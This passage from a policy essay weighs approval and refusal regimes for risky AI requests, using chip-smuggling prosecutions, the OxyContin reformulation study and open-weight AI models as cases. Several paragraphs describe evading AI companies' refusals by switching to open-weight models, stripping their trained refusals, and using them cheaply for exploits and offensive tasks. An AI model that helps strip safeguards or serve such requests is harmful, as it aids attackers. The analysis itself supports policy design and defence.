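In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The company and its owner had used false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. A month earlier, prosecutors had charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100 chips to China. Prosecutors said one company involved, Janford Realtor, had never taken part in a property deal despite its name.

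In a much bigger case in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over the alleged diversion of servers to China. They allege in the indictment that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that the defendants used thousands of dummy servers to deceive people who came to check on the real ones.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. If each chip and its share of the server cost $30,000, that would be about 100,000 chips. Trade data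 can reveal a suspicious flow of goods, but it can't show which buyer lied or whether the seller should have known about the lie.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged such smuggling.

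He still defended Nvidia's conduct, writing in Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. This claim is narrow because a seller that doesn't look closely at its customers will rarely believe they are smugglers. Huang also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, was diverting them, but that recent media reports had raised more questions.

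Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that no company can stop smuggling alone. He is probably right, since a chip can pass through several owners after Nvidia sells it. But Nvidia earns money from the first sale, so it is not an independent approver. Senators wanted to know how the diversion worked and how many chips it involved. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* examines the questions that remain unanswered.

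### What OxyContin users did next

OxyContin releases its dose over 12 hours, but people who misused it could crush the pills to get the full dose at once. In 2010, its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version that was hard to crush. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) studied whether users then moved to heroin.

The change happened everywhere at once, so no state could serve as an untreated comparison. But it mattered more in some states than in others. In surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed users to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been common. The basic model was

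Y(s,t) = α(s) + γ(t) + δ(t)M(s) + ε(s,t).

Y is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, and M is the state's earlier rate of OxyContin misuse. The term α allows for lasting differences between states, γ for changes that affected the whole country in a given year, and ε for everything else. The important term is δ, which measures how strongly earlier misuse predicts deaths in each year, compared with 2009.

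Before 2010, states with high and low OxyContin misuse had almost the same level and trend of heroin deaths. Their heroin deaths began to diverge in the year after the change. Each percentage-point fall in misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. In a state of 5 million people where misuse fell from 1% to 0.6%, that would mean about 62 extra heroin deaths a year.

Heroin deaths roughly tripled between 2010 and 2013, and Alpert and colleagues calculated that the new pill might explain as much as 80% of the rise. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%, but the pill had no net effect on total overdose deaths.

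Other policies changed around the same time, but the results held when the researchers left out Florida, which had cracked down on pill mills, and when they accounted for prescription databases. Earlier misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general did not, which also suggests that the new pill was the cause.

Not everyone accepts that it was the main cause. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence on such policies as limited and mixed, and cites research in which people began moving to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also saw a slight rise from 2007, but that earlier rise wouldn't explain the sharp break after 2010, or why the break was larger in states with more OxyContin misuse. The 80% estimate is less certain than the effect itself, because it applies differences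 between states to the whole country.

Purdue's new pill stopped a lot of OxyContin misuse, but the share of overdose deaths it prevented (s in the break-even rule) was about zero. An AI company's refusals could likewise stop a lot of misuse of its own model without preventing much harm.

### Models without an approver

If Anthropic or OpenAI refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy, and run it on their own computer. No company then approves the requests or keeps a central log. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access. Users can also often remove a model's trained refusals. In one evaluation, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology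 tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

A user who switches to an open-weight model gives up some capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on general benchmarks. The gap was 64 days when the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days by 3 December. It will keep growing by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

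The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. That placed it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. AISI had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months using its own tests, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

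Public benchmarks may understate the gap between open and closed models, because developers can train their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Companies with closed models also have stronger models that they haven't released, though those don't help defenders who can't use them.

Cost offers little protection against attacks. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

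### What a few months are worth

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June 2026 that restricting closed models no longer made much difference. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) gives this some support, reporting that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. Both a burglar and a tester's firm that couldn't get request A approved could use the same model.

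Calling the restrictions moot goes too far, though. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. An attacker limited to older capabilities can do less damage, especially if defenders already have newer ones. Each new closed model also starts a new period of exclusive access, so restrictions can keep attackers several months behind for as long as open models trail closed ones.

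The break-even example gives a rough idea of the value of a six-month gap. Suppose criminals could use a new capability to do harm for 24 months before defences catch up, and an open-weight model offers the same capability after six. If all the malicious users then switch, approval can stop harm for only the first quarter of the period. The share of harm it stops over the 24 months falls from 70% to 17.5%. The share that audit averts falls from 30% to 7.5%, because the log no longer records the users who left. If the provider keeps requiring approval for the full 24 months, the break-even H rises from about $450,000 to about $1.8 million.

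But the provider could drop the requirement after six months. Honest users would then no longer face delays that prevented nothing, and the break-even H for those six months would be $450,000 again. An approval requirement should therefore end, or at least become lighter, once a freely available model can do the same thing equally well. Some malicious users won't switch, though, because they lack the skill to run their own model or don't know that they can. The provider should measure how many stay before it drops the requirement.

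The calculation also leaves out how defenders use the delay, which achieves much less if nobody fixes anything. If software makers fix half of the dangerous flaws in six months, the open-weight model arrives too late to exploit that half on updated machines. Defenders can't use every extra week equally well, though. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to attacks.

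Developers of open-weight models can delay public access too. In August 2026, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, Epoch AI was ranking it as an open-weight model. Once people have copies of the weights, Z.ai can't restore the restriction.

For request C, the pathogen work, a few months would help if DNA suppliers used them to improve their screening, but most new vaccines would take longer. The AISI and Epoch AI cyber tests didn't measure the gap in biology, which may differ from the gap in cybersecurity.

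The gap matters least for request B. A police department could avoid the AI company's log by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would still need the location, purchase and message data. Whoever controls that data can require approval and keep a log, whichever model the department uses.

### Making evasion harder

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, as the Tumbler Ridge user did by opening a second account. They do less to reveal a false purpose. Janford Realtor could have supplied a genuine business registration, and a check of its address and owners might have found nothing wrong. A reviewer would have done better to ask why a company with that name needed AI chips.

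If AI companies shared records of refusals and bans, they could catch people who go from one approver to the next, as prescription databases can catch patients who go from doctor to doctor. McDonald and Carlson's patients looked unusual only when someone counted all 32 prescriptions together. But a mistake by one company could shut an honest tester out of every major model, so the tester would need a way to see the entry and appeal it. Companies should treat a refusal for missing paperwork differently from one for a forged contract, so the shared record would need to include the reason.

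Site inspections can test claims about physical things. CNAS reported in 2025 that the US export bureau had a single officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, who could have visited only a small share of buyers. If the Super Micro allegations are true, even these visits can fail when inspectors count machines without checking that they work. Inspectors would do better to arrive unannounced, compare serial numbers with the sales records and test some of the machines.

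Site visits would add little to request A, because an inspector can't count copies of an exploit. They could help with request C before approval, because an inspector can see whether the laboratory exists and has suitable safety equipment, and whether the named biologist works there. The inspector still couldn't tell what someone will do with the answer in another building.

Penalties for false applications work best against people who have something to lose and live where prosecutors can reach them. American law allows up to 20 years in prison for deliberate export violations. If an intermediary expects to make $5 million and has a 10% chance of getting caught, a fine alone would have to exceed $50 million to make the scheme unprofitable. Someone who never travels to the United States or to a country that would extradite them may have almost no chance of facing either punishment.

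It therefore helps to require a signature from someone who can be penalized for a false statement, such as an officer of the testing firm in request A. The penalty should also apply to an officer who signs without checking. Otherwise the firm's safest policy would be to learn as little as possible about its clients.
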